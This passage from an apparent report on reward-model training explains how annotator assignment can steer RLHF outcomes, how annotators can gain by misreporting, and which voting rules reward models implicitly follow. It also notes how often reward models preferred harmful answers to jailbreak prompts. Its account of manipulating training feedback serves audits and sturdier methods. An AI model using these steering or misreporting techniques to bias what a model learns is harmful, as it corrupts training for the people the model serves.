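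The results for road videos are steadier. In that data, 48 people had rated how hazardous short clips looked, and each assignment used 18 ratings per person and three per clip. Steering upward raised the model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downward lowered them by 3.5. The share of clips scored above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering. With six ratings per clip, the score changes were +3.9 and −2.5. When the researchers shuffled each person's past deviations across clips, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero, as expected if steering relies on differences between subjects.

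In theory a collector could do much more. Liu and colleagues construct a group of 27 people who each rank three answers. If everyone judged all three pairs, one ranking would win every contest by 15 votes to 12. If each person judges only one pair, with nine people per pair, a collector can assign them so that the opposite ranking wins every contest by six votes to three. The collector can reverse the result on a pair only if at least five of the 27 dissent, since five make a majority of a panel of nine. Strict quotas also make steering harder. The researchers tested whether a collector who knew every DICES judgement in advance could produce certain patterns of majorities. All 16 attempts succeeded on the 350-response data, but only four of 16 succeeded on the 990-response data, where panels had to match on both location and gender and many people had not judged a given response.

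The most successful remedy was to assign half of the videos by a rule that did not depend on judgements and let the collector assign the rest. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points with one type of image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another, and people still gave all 864 ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set number of clips from each of four groups of similar clips helped less, and a comparable rule did not reliably help on the safety data.

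These experiments show that steering is possible, but not whether any company has done it or how large the effect would be in a commercial model. They replay old judgements from small panels, and the collector in the 350-response tests had 100 past judgements from each person for every three new ones. A vendor that employs the same annotators for months could have similar records. The models also learned from ratings of single items rather than comparisons, and nobody used them to train a chatbot.

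### When annotators misreport

So far we have assumed that annotators answer honestly, but an annotator who cares how the trained model behaves may get a better result by lying. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a result they like more by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two published methods for combining conflicting preferences are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is designed to find the model with the greatest total benefit to annotators.

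The proof represents each answer as a list of features, and an annotator's benefit as a weighted sum of them. The two features in its example could be detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Dana cares only about detail and Eli only about warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Eli's true benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
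| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Dana's benefit if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Dana's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If everyone reports honestly, the method chooses A. If Dana instead answers as though she dislikes warmth as much as she likes detail, the method chooses B. Her true benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Eli gets nothing.

A second example shows that one annotator's false report can reduce the total benefit by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose ten annotators care mildly about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, and nobody cares about emoji. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate, with no emoji or brand mention. Answer B is full of emoji, mentions the brand very slightly (0.01) and has no accuracy. With honest reports, A's total is about 1 and B's is 0.01. But if the eleventh annotator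 claims to care about emoji with a weight of 1, B's reported total slightly exceeds A's. The method then picks B, and the true total benefit falls about a hundredfold while the eleventh annotator gains 0.01. If the brand mention were ten times fainter, the total would fall about a thousandfold.

The lie succeeds because the method assumes each preference is as strong as it appears. The ten honest annotators have weak preferences, and the liar claims one as strong as all of theirs together. Annotators can exaggerate this way even if they only choose between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who picks long answers 95% of the time instead of 75% raises the apparent lead of long answers from 1.10 points to 2.94. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would not catch this, because exaggerating makes an annotator look more consistent.

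According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF would approach a strategyproof voting rule if annotators could change only which answer they choose, and not how reliably they choose it. The remaining difference shrinks exponentially as honest annotators become more decisive, so exaggeration should matter most on questions where people are torn. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ordinary reward models, which pool everyone's comparisons, can also reward misreporting because they resemble the Borda rule.

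These proofs show that people have an incentive to misreport, but not how often they act on it. Most paid annotators probably care more about keeping the job than about the opinions in the model's output. If the company checks their answers against gold labels, their strongest incentive may be to give the answers they think it wants, which is also misreporting.

### What honesty costs

A strategyproof method, meaning one that removes every incentive to lie, would perform badly in the worst case. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, a strategyproof rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible outcomes must follow one fixed voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to RLHF. Suppose 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, judge several answers. One of them likes A best and B almost as much. The other 39 like B best and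 get nothing from A. A method that always follows the first annotator picks A, for a total benefit of 1, when B would have given almost 40. With k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, and choosing an annotator at random does not improve on that.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for error in the estimates, it then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights the data permit. The median is hard to manipulate. If five annotators give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the median is 0.3 and the average is 0.12. If the last annotator instead claims a weight of 100, the median stays at 0.3 but the average jumps to 20. In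 the emoji example, the lie leaves the median weight on emoji at zero.

The most an annotator can gain by lying under this method is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour that a lie might bring about, and not only good behaviour. The guaranteed limit on lost benefit is roughly

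√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The first term falls as the number of annotators k grows, but the second rises. To keep the second term constant when k doubles, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons, so the company needs eight times as many in total, which is expensive. The method also needs each annotator's individual answers, so a company that stores only majority votes could not use it.

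The guarantee also assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, but real features are often linked. An answer can rarely become both more thorough and shorter, for example. The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, so it resists exaggeration but discounts strong preferences that are real. If three people mildly dislike a feature (−0.1 each) and two badly need it (+1 each), the average is 0.34, which favours the feature, but the median is −0.1, which counts against it.

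Another approach is to pay people in ways that encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can do this for subjective questions, even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

### What an audit should disclose

A company could report how many people took part, how many judgements each one gave and which groups they came from, and all of it could be true of a steered model. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits also record the assignment rules and what information the collector had. Together with the problems of screening and misreporting, this suggests that an audit should disclose:

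- the entrance test, its gold labels and cut-offs, and how rejected applicants answered
- whom the company removed later, for what reason, and how the average judgement changed as a result
- the rule that assigned people to items, and whether whoever ran it could see past judgements linked to individuals
- who judged which item and how they answered, under pseudonyms
- how much the model changes when the company trains it on different neutral assignments

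The last item is hard to provide afterwards. The DICES experiments could compare assignments because their annotators had already judged far more responses than any one assignment used. In ordinary annotation, nobody knows what Alice would have said about the response that went to Bob. The company would have to plan in advance to give some responses to extra annotators, chosen by a rule that ignores past judgements. If their answers differ systematically from those of the collector's panels on the same responses, the assignment has probably affected the result.

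Annotators can misreport more effectively once they understand how the company will combine their answers. If the company gives the rules to an independent auditor before collection starts and publishes them when it ends, annotators cannot use the rules to plan false answers, and the company cannot quietly change the rules after seeing the answers.

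## The voting rule hidden in reward model training

Even when a company has the right annotators and they all judge honestly, the rule that combines their choices can change which answer wins. Training a reward model by minimising the logistic loss settles disagreements between annotators much as the Borda voting rule would.

### One hundred annotators and three answers

Suppose 100 annotators each judge every pair among three answers to the same prompt. Fifty-one rank A first, B second and C third. The other 49 rank B first, C second and A third.

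| Pair | Votes | Share predicted by the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 for A | 33% for A |
| A against C | 51 to 49 for A | 69% for A |
| B against C | 100 to 0 for B | 82% for B |

A beats each of the other two answers head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 0, B +0.71 and C −0.80, so B comes first. A model that starts out giving the three answers equally often will give B 97% of the time after training at β = 5.

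No set of scores could reproduce all three results. A is almost level with both B and C, which would put B and C almost level with each other, yet every annotator prefers B to C. The fit therefore matches the average vote shares even though it mispredicts each contest. Its predictions for A, 33% and 69%, average 51%, A's actual average share of the votes. These averages are the Borda scores: 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B and 0.245 for C.

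### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under those conditions, the model's scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

The proof takes a few lines. For a single prompt, the loss is

L(r) = −E[P(y preferred to y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))]

where y and y′ are random draws from the pool of candidate answers. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

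E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] − E[P(y preferred to z)]

where z is another random draw. The first term is the average share of votes that the reward model predicts for y, and the second is the Borda score of y. At the minimum the rate of change is zero, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it always increases with r(y). A higher Borda score therefore goes with a higher reward. (An answer drawn against itself counts as half a win, which does not affect the order here.)

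Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For example, if everyone prefers one answer to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score rises. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty of strength λ on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds λ · r(y) to the right-hand side. That term also increases with r(y), so the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

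Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that a single true set of scores had produced the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

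### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who the annotator is, which instructions they had, and lapses of judgement. Reward model training has to average over this hidden context, and does so by the Borda rule.

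They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of every 100 students lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 gain 50 units each. The students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, although mentioning it would bring a net gain of 920 units. With only two answers, Borda scores are vote shares, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

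The Borda rule counts where an answer stands in each person's ranking, but not how much the person gains from it. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise that such influence can be dangerous. If hidden context acts like random noise with the same spread for every answer, the fitted reward model still generally ranks answers by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone. Voting theorists call a rule's worst-case loss of benefit its distortion.

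Developers can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and left out which criterion each annotator had used. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A drop like this shows that the data lack something important, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

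They also tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of the pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. Another version of the new method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, reduced the figure to 13%. This version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

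### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The 100 annotators' votes can also produce a different winner. Suppose the company first reduces each pair to its majority label, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice. The training data then contain three labels: A over B, A over C, and B over C. A wins twice, B once and C never, so A comes first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model fitted to majority labels ranks answers by how many contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. This follows from the Borda theorem. Once the company has turned every contest into 100% or 0%, an answer's average share of the votes is simply the share of contests it has won. (In this example the scores would drift apart for ever without a penalty on large ones.)

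A step that looks like data cleaning has therefore changed the winner from B to A. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it ignores the margin of each win. A's 51–49 win over B counts as much as B's 100–0 win over C, so A comes first even though 49 people ranked it last.

### Near-duplicate answers

Now suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If the company had left C out, A would have beaten B by 51 votes to 49 and led by 0.04 points. With C included, B leads A by 0.71, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

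Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them is that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. The Borda rule breaks this condition but, as Stanford explains, meets a weaker one that lets the order also depend on how many options people place between A and B. If C is a real alternative, the 49 people who put it between B and A have given some evidence that they like A much less than B. But if C is a paraphrase of B, its position mostly shows that the company included B twice.

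Candidate pools can easily contain near-duplicates because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Adding near-duplicates does not always help the answer they resemble. Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotators who valued food, art and romance differently. With the original descriptions, a standard reward model gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first.

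An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of people prefer the art answer to the romance answer, 55% prefer art to food, and 80% prefer romance to food. Romance has the highest Borda score, at 0.60, and art is second with 0.575. Now suppose we add a second romance answer that people like exactly as much as the first. Art's score rises to 0.583 because a majority prefers it to both romance answers, while each romance answer falls to 0.567 because it ties with the other.

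Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight. Their method represents answers as points in a space of possible answers, with similar answers close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, so two near-duplicates roughly split the weight that one of them would have had alone. In the loss, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. With this weighting, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the Paris scores. In the invented example, romance is first again, although art still beats each of the others head to head. The method makes the Borda ranking more stable but does not replace it with majority rule.

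Procaccia and colleagues' method would not make A win in the first example. If A has a weight of ½ and B and C have ¼ each, B still wins by 0.62 to 0.505, with each answer's comparison with itself counted as half a win. Their proof that the method is stable assumes that people choose almost at random between nearly identical answers. But here all 100 annotators preferred B to C, as they might if C contained an obvious typing error. The company could restore A's lead of 0.04 by leaving out the comparisons between B and C, but the reward model would then learn nothing from them about typing errors.

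The designer also has to decide what counts as similar. Procaccia and colleagues measured distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that another model produces to represent each text. An embedding might place "take 10 mg" very close to "take 100 mg", and the method would then give little weight to a comparison that could matter a lot. The designer must also set the boundaries of the space, which affect every weight. In one two-dimensional illustration, an answer at the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate cuts this to 0.025, but the new answer has a weight of 0.395, so the two together have more weight than the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common near-duplicates are in practice, and they note that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct types.

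### Ranking a pair against unanimous opinion

When everyone ranks all the answers and puts one above another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, so a fit with unrestricted scores also ranks it higher. A real reward model uses the same limited set of parameters to score every answer, so a change that improves one score alters others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can make a reward model rank two answers in the opposite order to everyone's preference.

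The following example adapts their proof. The reward model scores each answer as a weighted sum of only two features, detail and clarity. Seventy annotators value detail and clarity equally. The other thirty value clarity but dislike detail twice as strongly as they value clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Benefit to each of the 70 | Benefit to each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 |
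| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

All 100 prefer the edited short answer to the original. The groups rank the first three answers in opposite orders, so the vote on each pair of them splits 70 to 30. The best-fitting scores for those votes are 1.15 for the long answer, 0.58 for the medium one and 0 for the short one. A reward model can produce exactly these scores by giving detail a weight of 0.58 and clarity a weight of zero, even though everyone values clarity.

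Now suppose the company compares the edited answer with the original once for every hundred comparisons of each disputed pair. The weights change only slightly, to about 0.57 for detail and 0.02 for clarity. The edited answer loses more for its missing detail than it gains for clarity, so it scores 0.11 points below the original. Ge and colleagues' own proof does not require such unequal numbers of comparisons, since every annotator in their construction ranks every answer.

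Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as competition among comparisons for limited influence on the model's weights. When annotators disagree, the loss penalises large differences in score, so the fit cannot satisfy every comparison just by making the weights larger. Kinds of comparison that occur often, or that involve large differences between answers, have the most influence, while a small improvement that everyone likes may have very little.

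A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. For each size of model, the proofs construct a set of answers that causes the failure, so they show that it is possible but not that it is common.

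Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in training guided by a few written principles, each treated as a voter. One answer can easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another. If the reward model still scores it lower, it goes against every principle it was meant to combine.

Switching to majority labels does not help. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for linear reward models that uses only majority labels can also reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy find that a linear reward model preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every possible direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. If the sizes vary, covering the directions evenly is not enough. No real dataset meets these conditions, but a developer could check whether a few kinds of difference dominate the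 comparisons and, if so, give the others more weight.

### Which voting criteria suit a reward model

Unanimity and Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a Condorcet winner come first, were designed for elections with a fixed list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) restates unanimity for reward models, whose scores must also apply to new answers and new people. In this version, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the scores must differ by more than that margin, even when both answers are new.

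Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing. They say it captures majority preference, but the formula compares average benefit. In the Pell Grant example, it would require the chatbot to mention the grant, which may be the better outcome but goes against the wishes of 80% of students. They also consider some criteria less relevant to reward models, including a ban on ties and strategyproofness. They argue that strategyproofness matters less when there are very many possible answers and the result is a set of scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples of annotators who gain by lying suggest that it still matters.

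### Broadly acceptable or bland

Failing to pick a Condorcet winner is not necessarily a fault. In the first example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last. If the three answers are really different, B is a sensible compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the case for the Borda rule, which favours answers many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority prefers and many others dislike.

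Critics object that such a rule favours bland answers, so a chatbot trained this way would seldom be offensive but also seldom be funny. For example, A might be a joke that 51 people love and 49 find tasteless, and B a polite remark that nobody minds.

The votes alone cannot settle the argument, because the rankings would be the same whether the 49 find A offensive or just a little less funny than the others, and whether the 51 find B acceptable or dreadful. A high Borda score also may not show broad acceptability, since an answer can earn one by beating many poor alternatives in the candidate pool.

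### Why RLHF works anyway

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on cost for why RLHF has worked so well even though the standard fit can rank a Condorcet winner second. Companies usually pay for only one annotator per pair, even when they compare several answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

With one label per pair, one answer gets 100% of the vote and the other gets 0%, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. If one answer wins all its contests, the reward model ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF is Condorcet consistent under these conditions, but they call this "largely incidental" because it results from collecting only one label per pair to save money. They recommend that companies that collect several judgements per pair use the majority label.

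The result concerns the labels the company collected, which can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose the company picks a random annotator from the 100 for each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its own 49% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. If one randomly chosen annotator judges all three pairs, as in InstructGPT, A wins 51% of the time and B 49%.

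Training can also end up following the Borda rule again when a reward model learns from many prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts raise the same disagreement, each pair of answers has one label per prompt, and the reward model cannot tell the prompts apart. About 51% of the labels will favour A over B, and almost the same share will favour A over C. The fit then averages these labels much as it would average many annotators' votes on a single prompt, and B comes first again.

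Agreement among annotators is a simpler explanation for the success of RLHF. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods have worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer, any reasonable voting rule will choose it, so good results on such tasks are little evidence that the rule handles disagreement well.

### How a challenger could identify the rule

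If a company says only that it "trained a Bradley–Terry reward model", a challenger can't tell which voting rule it used. The challenger would also need to know how many annotators judged each pair, and whether the company kept all their votes, took the majority or discarded close results.

The challenger would also need the full set of candidate answers and the number of times annotators compared each pair. Stanford warns that the link to the Borda rule weakens when a company compares some kinds of answer more often than others. In the first example, A wins if nobody compares B with C, but B takes the lead once annotators compare B with C about once for every 48 comparisons of each other pair. The result also depends on which annotators judged which pairs. If the 51 judged every comparison of A with B, and the 49 judged every comparison of A with C, A would always beat B and always lose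 to C. Since everyone prefers B to C, all three answers would tie.

Finally, the challenger would need to know whether the company removed or reweighted near-duplicates, how it measured similarity, and what penalty it placed on large scores.

With the individual votes and the reward model's scores, a challenger could test the company's account. Prompts with three or more answers are most informative when the Borda and Copeland rules rank those answers differently. If the scores usually follow the Borda order, the company probably kept the split votes. Prompts with only two answers reveal little, because the two rules always agree on them. The challenger could also count how often the scores reverse a unanimous preference, and refit the reward model without suspected duplicates to see whether the winner changes.

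The right objection depends on which rule the company used. Under the Borda rule, a challenger can ask why C was in the pool. With majority labels, the 49 people who ranked A last can ask why a two-vote margin counted as much as a unanimous vote.

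## What the choice of rule costs, and the alternatives

Someone who rejects the default rule has to propose another, and every alternative has a drawback. Some need information that companies do not collect, and others give up something the default rule does well. A fair comparison starts with how much any rule can lose when votes are its only input.

### What votes conceal

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Twenty of them get a benefit of 1 from A and nothing from B. The other 80 get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. On average A is better, by 0.20 to 0.08. Suppose also that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

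P(person prefers y to y′) = σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′)))

Here u is the person's benefit from an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η (eta) measures how sharply choices respond to a difference in benefit. At η = 5, each of the 20 picks A 99.3% of the time. The 80 care so little about the difference that each picks B only 62% of the time. A gets about 20 votes from the first group and 30 from the second, so the vote is roughly tied.

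If the letters are swapped, so that 20 people badly want B and 80 slightly prefer A, the vote is again 50–50, but B is now better. A company that sees one vote per person cannot tell these two populations apart, however many people it asks. This is because σ is curved, so the 20 care ten times as much as the 80, but their choices are only four times as far from an even split. Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares can reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit only if the formula is a straight line.

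Some randomness in people's choices is useful because it carries information about how strongly they feel. If everyone always picked the answer they liked better, B would win 80–20 whether the 80 cared a little or a lot. In practice, people who barely care choose less consistently, so a company that drops inconsistent annotators loses some of that information.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

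(best achievable average benefit) / (average benefit the method delivers)

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 4 means that in some population people get only a quarter of what they could have had.

With one vote per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. At η = 5 it is about 2.5, and the example above nearly reaches it. Add many more answers that the 80 people value at 0.1 and the 20 at nothing, just like B. Every contest is now a tie. A is worth 2.5 times as much as any other answer, but no rule can find it except by luck.

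Standard RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion than the unavoidable minimum, which a method called Nash learning achieves. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF trains the model to always give the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or about η²/4. At η = 10, the unavoidable minimum is 5, and RLHF's worst case is between roughly 10 and 25.

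These bounds apply to one prompt at a time, with unlimited votes and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They assume that everyone's benefits fit on the same scale from 0 to 1, that everyone has the same η, and that the aim is the highest average benefit. They also describe the worst case, so they do not measure how much a typical chatbot loses.

The drift penalty can make RLHF's worst case much worse. Suppose 97 of 100 people get a benefit of 1 from an expert's answer, 0.2 from a plain answer and 0 from an eccentric one. The other three get 1 from the eccentric answer and 0 from the other two. At η = 5, the plain answer beats the eccentric one by 71 votes to 29. But against the expert's answer, the eccentric answer wins 3.6% of the votes and the plain one wins 3.2%. If the expert's answer appears 200 times as often in the comparisons as either of the others, the votes against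 it determine the ranking, and the eccentric answer scores higher than the plain one.

This does no harm if the model learns to write the expert's answer. But if the starting model almost never writes anything like it, the penalty may prevent the model from learning to. Training then pushes the model towards the eccentric answer, and the average benefit is 0.03 when it could have been 0.19. In a similar example with η = 10 and two eccentrics among 10,000 people, the average benefit is 500 times smaller than it could have been. In general, this factor can grow exponentially with η, and it has no limit if the company pairs up answers in certain ways. For Nash learning, the factor still stays at about η/2, because the method compares only models that the penalty allows.

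The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Taking the compared answers from the starting model is therefore a sensible but unproven precaution, and a challenger should ask where those answers came from.

### Five things to ask for instead

| Alternative | What the company needs | What it does | What comes out |
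|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | The share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer | Looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats | One model, which may vary its answers |
| Protecting the worst-off group | A reward model for each group | Raises the lowest group average | One model |
| Welfare floors | Each annotator's own votes | Maximises average benefit while keeping everyone above a minimum | One model |
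| Several or personal reward models | Votes that it can trace to groups or individuals | Fits separate scores | Several models, or one that adapts to the user |
| Richer questions | More than one choice per person | Estimates how strongly people care | Better information for any rule |

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the single score. Developers train a program that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. The language model π then plays a game against an opponent π′:

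max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

P is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent wins more than half the time. During training, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. The paper tested the method on text summarization.

For a single prompt with no drift penalty, the solution is an older voting rule called a maximal lottery. Suppose A beats B with 55% of the vote, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 65%. Whichever answer is chosen, a majority prefers another. The maximal lottery picks B half the time, A a third and C a sixth. Each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, and every answer gets half the vote on average against this mix.

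Unlike the Borda rule, the lottery does not change when someone adds an exact copy of an answer, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still affect it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the lottery also stays the same if indifferent annotators choose at random, since their votes split evenly and leave the margins between answers unchanged.

The lottery's main weakness is that it always picks an answer that beats every other head to head, even if only narrowly. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, it would pick A, which 51 people ranked first and 49 ranked last. If the 51 only slightly prefer A and the 49 detest it, people are better off on average with B, the Borda winner. Nash learning therefore can do worse than Borda in some cases, even though it has the better worst-case guarantee.

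### Why a more detailed reward model does not settle it

A company may not be able to fit everybody's votes by building a better reward model, for reasons Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model turns an answer into a list of features and then scores them. The paper splits the model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One arises when the features don't distinguish two answers, and the other when they do but no set of scores matches the votes.

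Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. To match a two-to-one win, the winner's score must be 0.69 points higher (the logarithm of 2). The three leads should therefore add up to 2.08, but score differences around a circle always add up to zero, so no scores can fit all three results. A crude reward model that cannot tell A from C combines A's win over B and C's loss to B into an even record, so its error comes from a lack of detail rather than from conflict. A finer model separates A from C, but it cannot fit the circle. In this example the lowest possible total error is the same for both models, about 0.057 per comparison of two different answers, so the extra detail only moves the error from the first part (lack of detail) to the second (conflict).

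Dong and colleagues studied preferences over jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, and found that the first error fell and the second rose as the features became finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, a reward model whose finer features include the coarser ones can reproduce any scores the coarser model gives, so with enough data and exact fitting its total error cannot be higher. A rise in the total must have some other cause, such as how the researchers fitted or limited the scores.

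Despite that objection, a bigger reward model will not resolve a conflict between people's votes that no single score can express, though it will describe the conflict more accurately.

### Protecting whoever does worst

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) aims at the lowest benefit instead of the average. The developer sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model r_g for each group g, and looks for the language model that maximises

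min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

A majority can then no longer outvote a small group simply by being larger. But the company decides who counts as a group, and people who disagree with most of their own group get no protection.

A deeper problem is that the max–min rule's result depends on where each group is assumed to start. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant helps the low-income students but leaves each of the others one unit worse off. If everyone starts at zero when the chatbot leaves the grant out, mentioning it puts the lowest group at −1, so the rule favors leaving it out. If the low-income students start far behind the others, they are the worst-off group, so the rule favors mentioning it. Comparisons reveal only differences in benefit, so they cannot determine which starting point is right, and somebody has to choose one.

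*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a more flexible version, in which the designer sets a floor for each person. It treats a person's benefit as a weighted sum of features, such as detail and warmth. A model's "impact" is the amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with tossing a coin:

ψ = average over choices of (features of first answer − features of second) · (chance of giving the first − ½)

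A person's benefit from the model is then their weights multiplied by ψ and summed. This makes finding the model with the highest average benefit that keeps everyone above their floor a standard linear optimisation problem. The solution works like a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

In a simple example with four people, three care only about detail and one cares only about warmth. In three-quarters of the model's choices, gaining one unit of detail means giving up one unit of warmth, and the rule determines which answer the model gives. In the remaining quarter, one answer is better by one unit on both, and the model always gives that answer.

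| Rule | How often it favours detail in a trade-off | Each detail-lover's benefit | The warmth-lover's benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Nobody worse off than under a coin toss | Two times in three | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Highest minimum | Half the time | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Here the floor costs 40% of the average benefit and the max–min rule costs 60%.

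The paper applied the method to the choices of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over chatbot answers. Some people did worse than under a coin toss when the model maximised average benefit, and some did under ordinary RLHF. Floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered the average benefit more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

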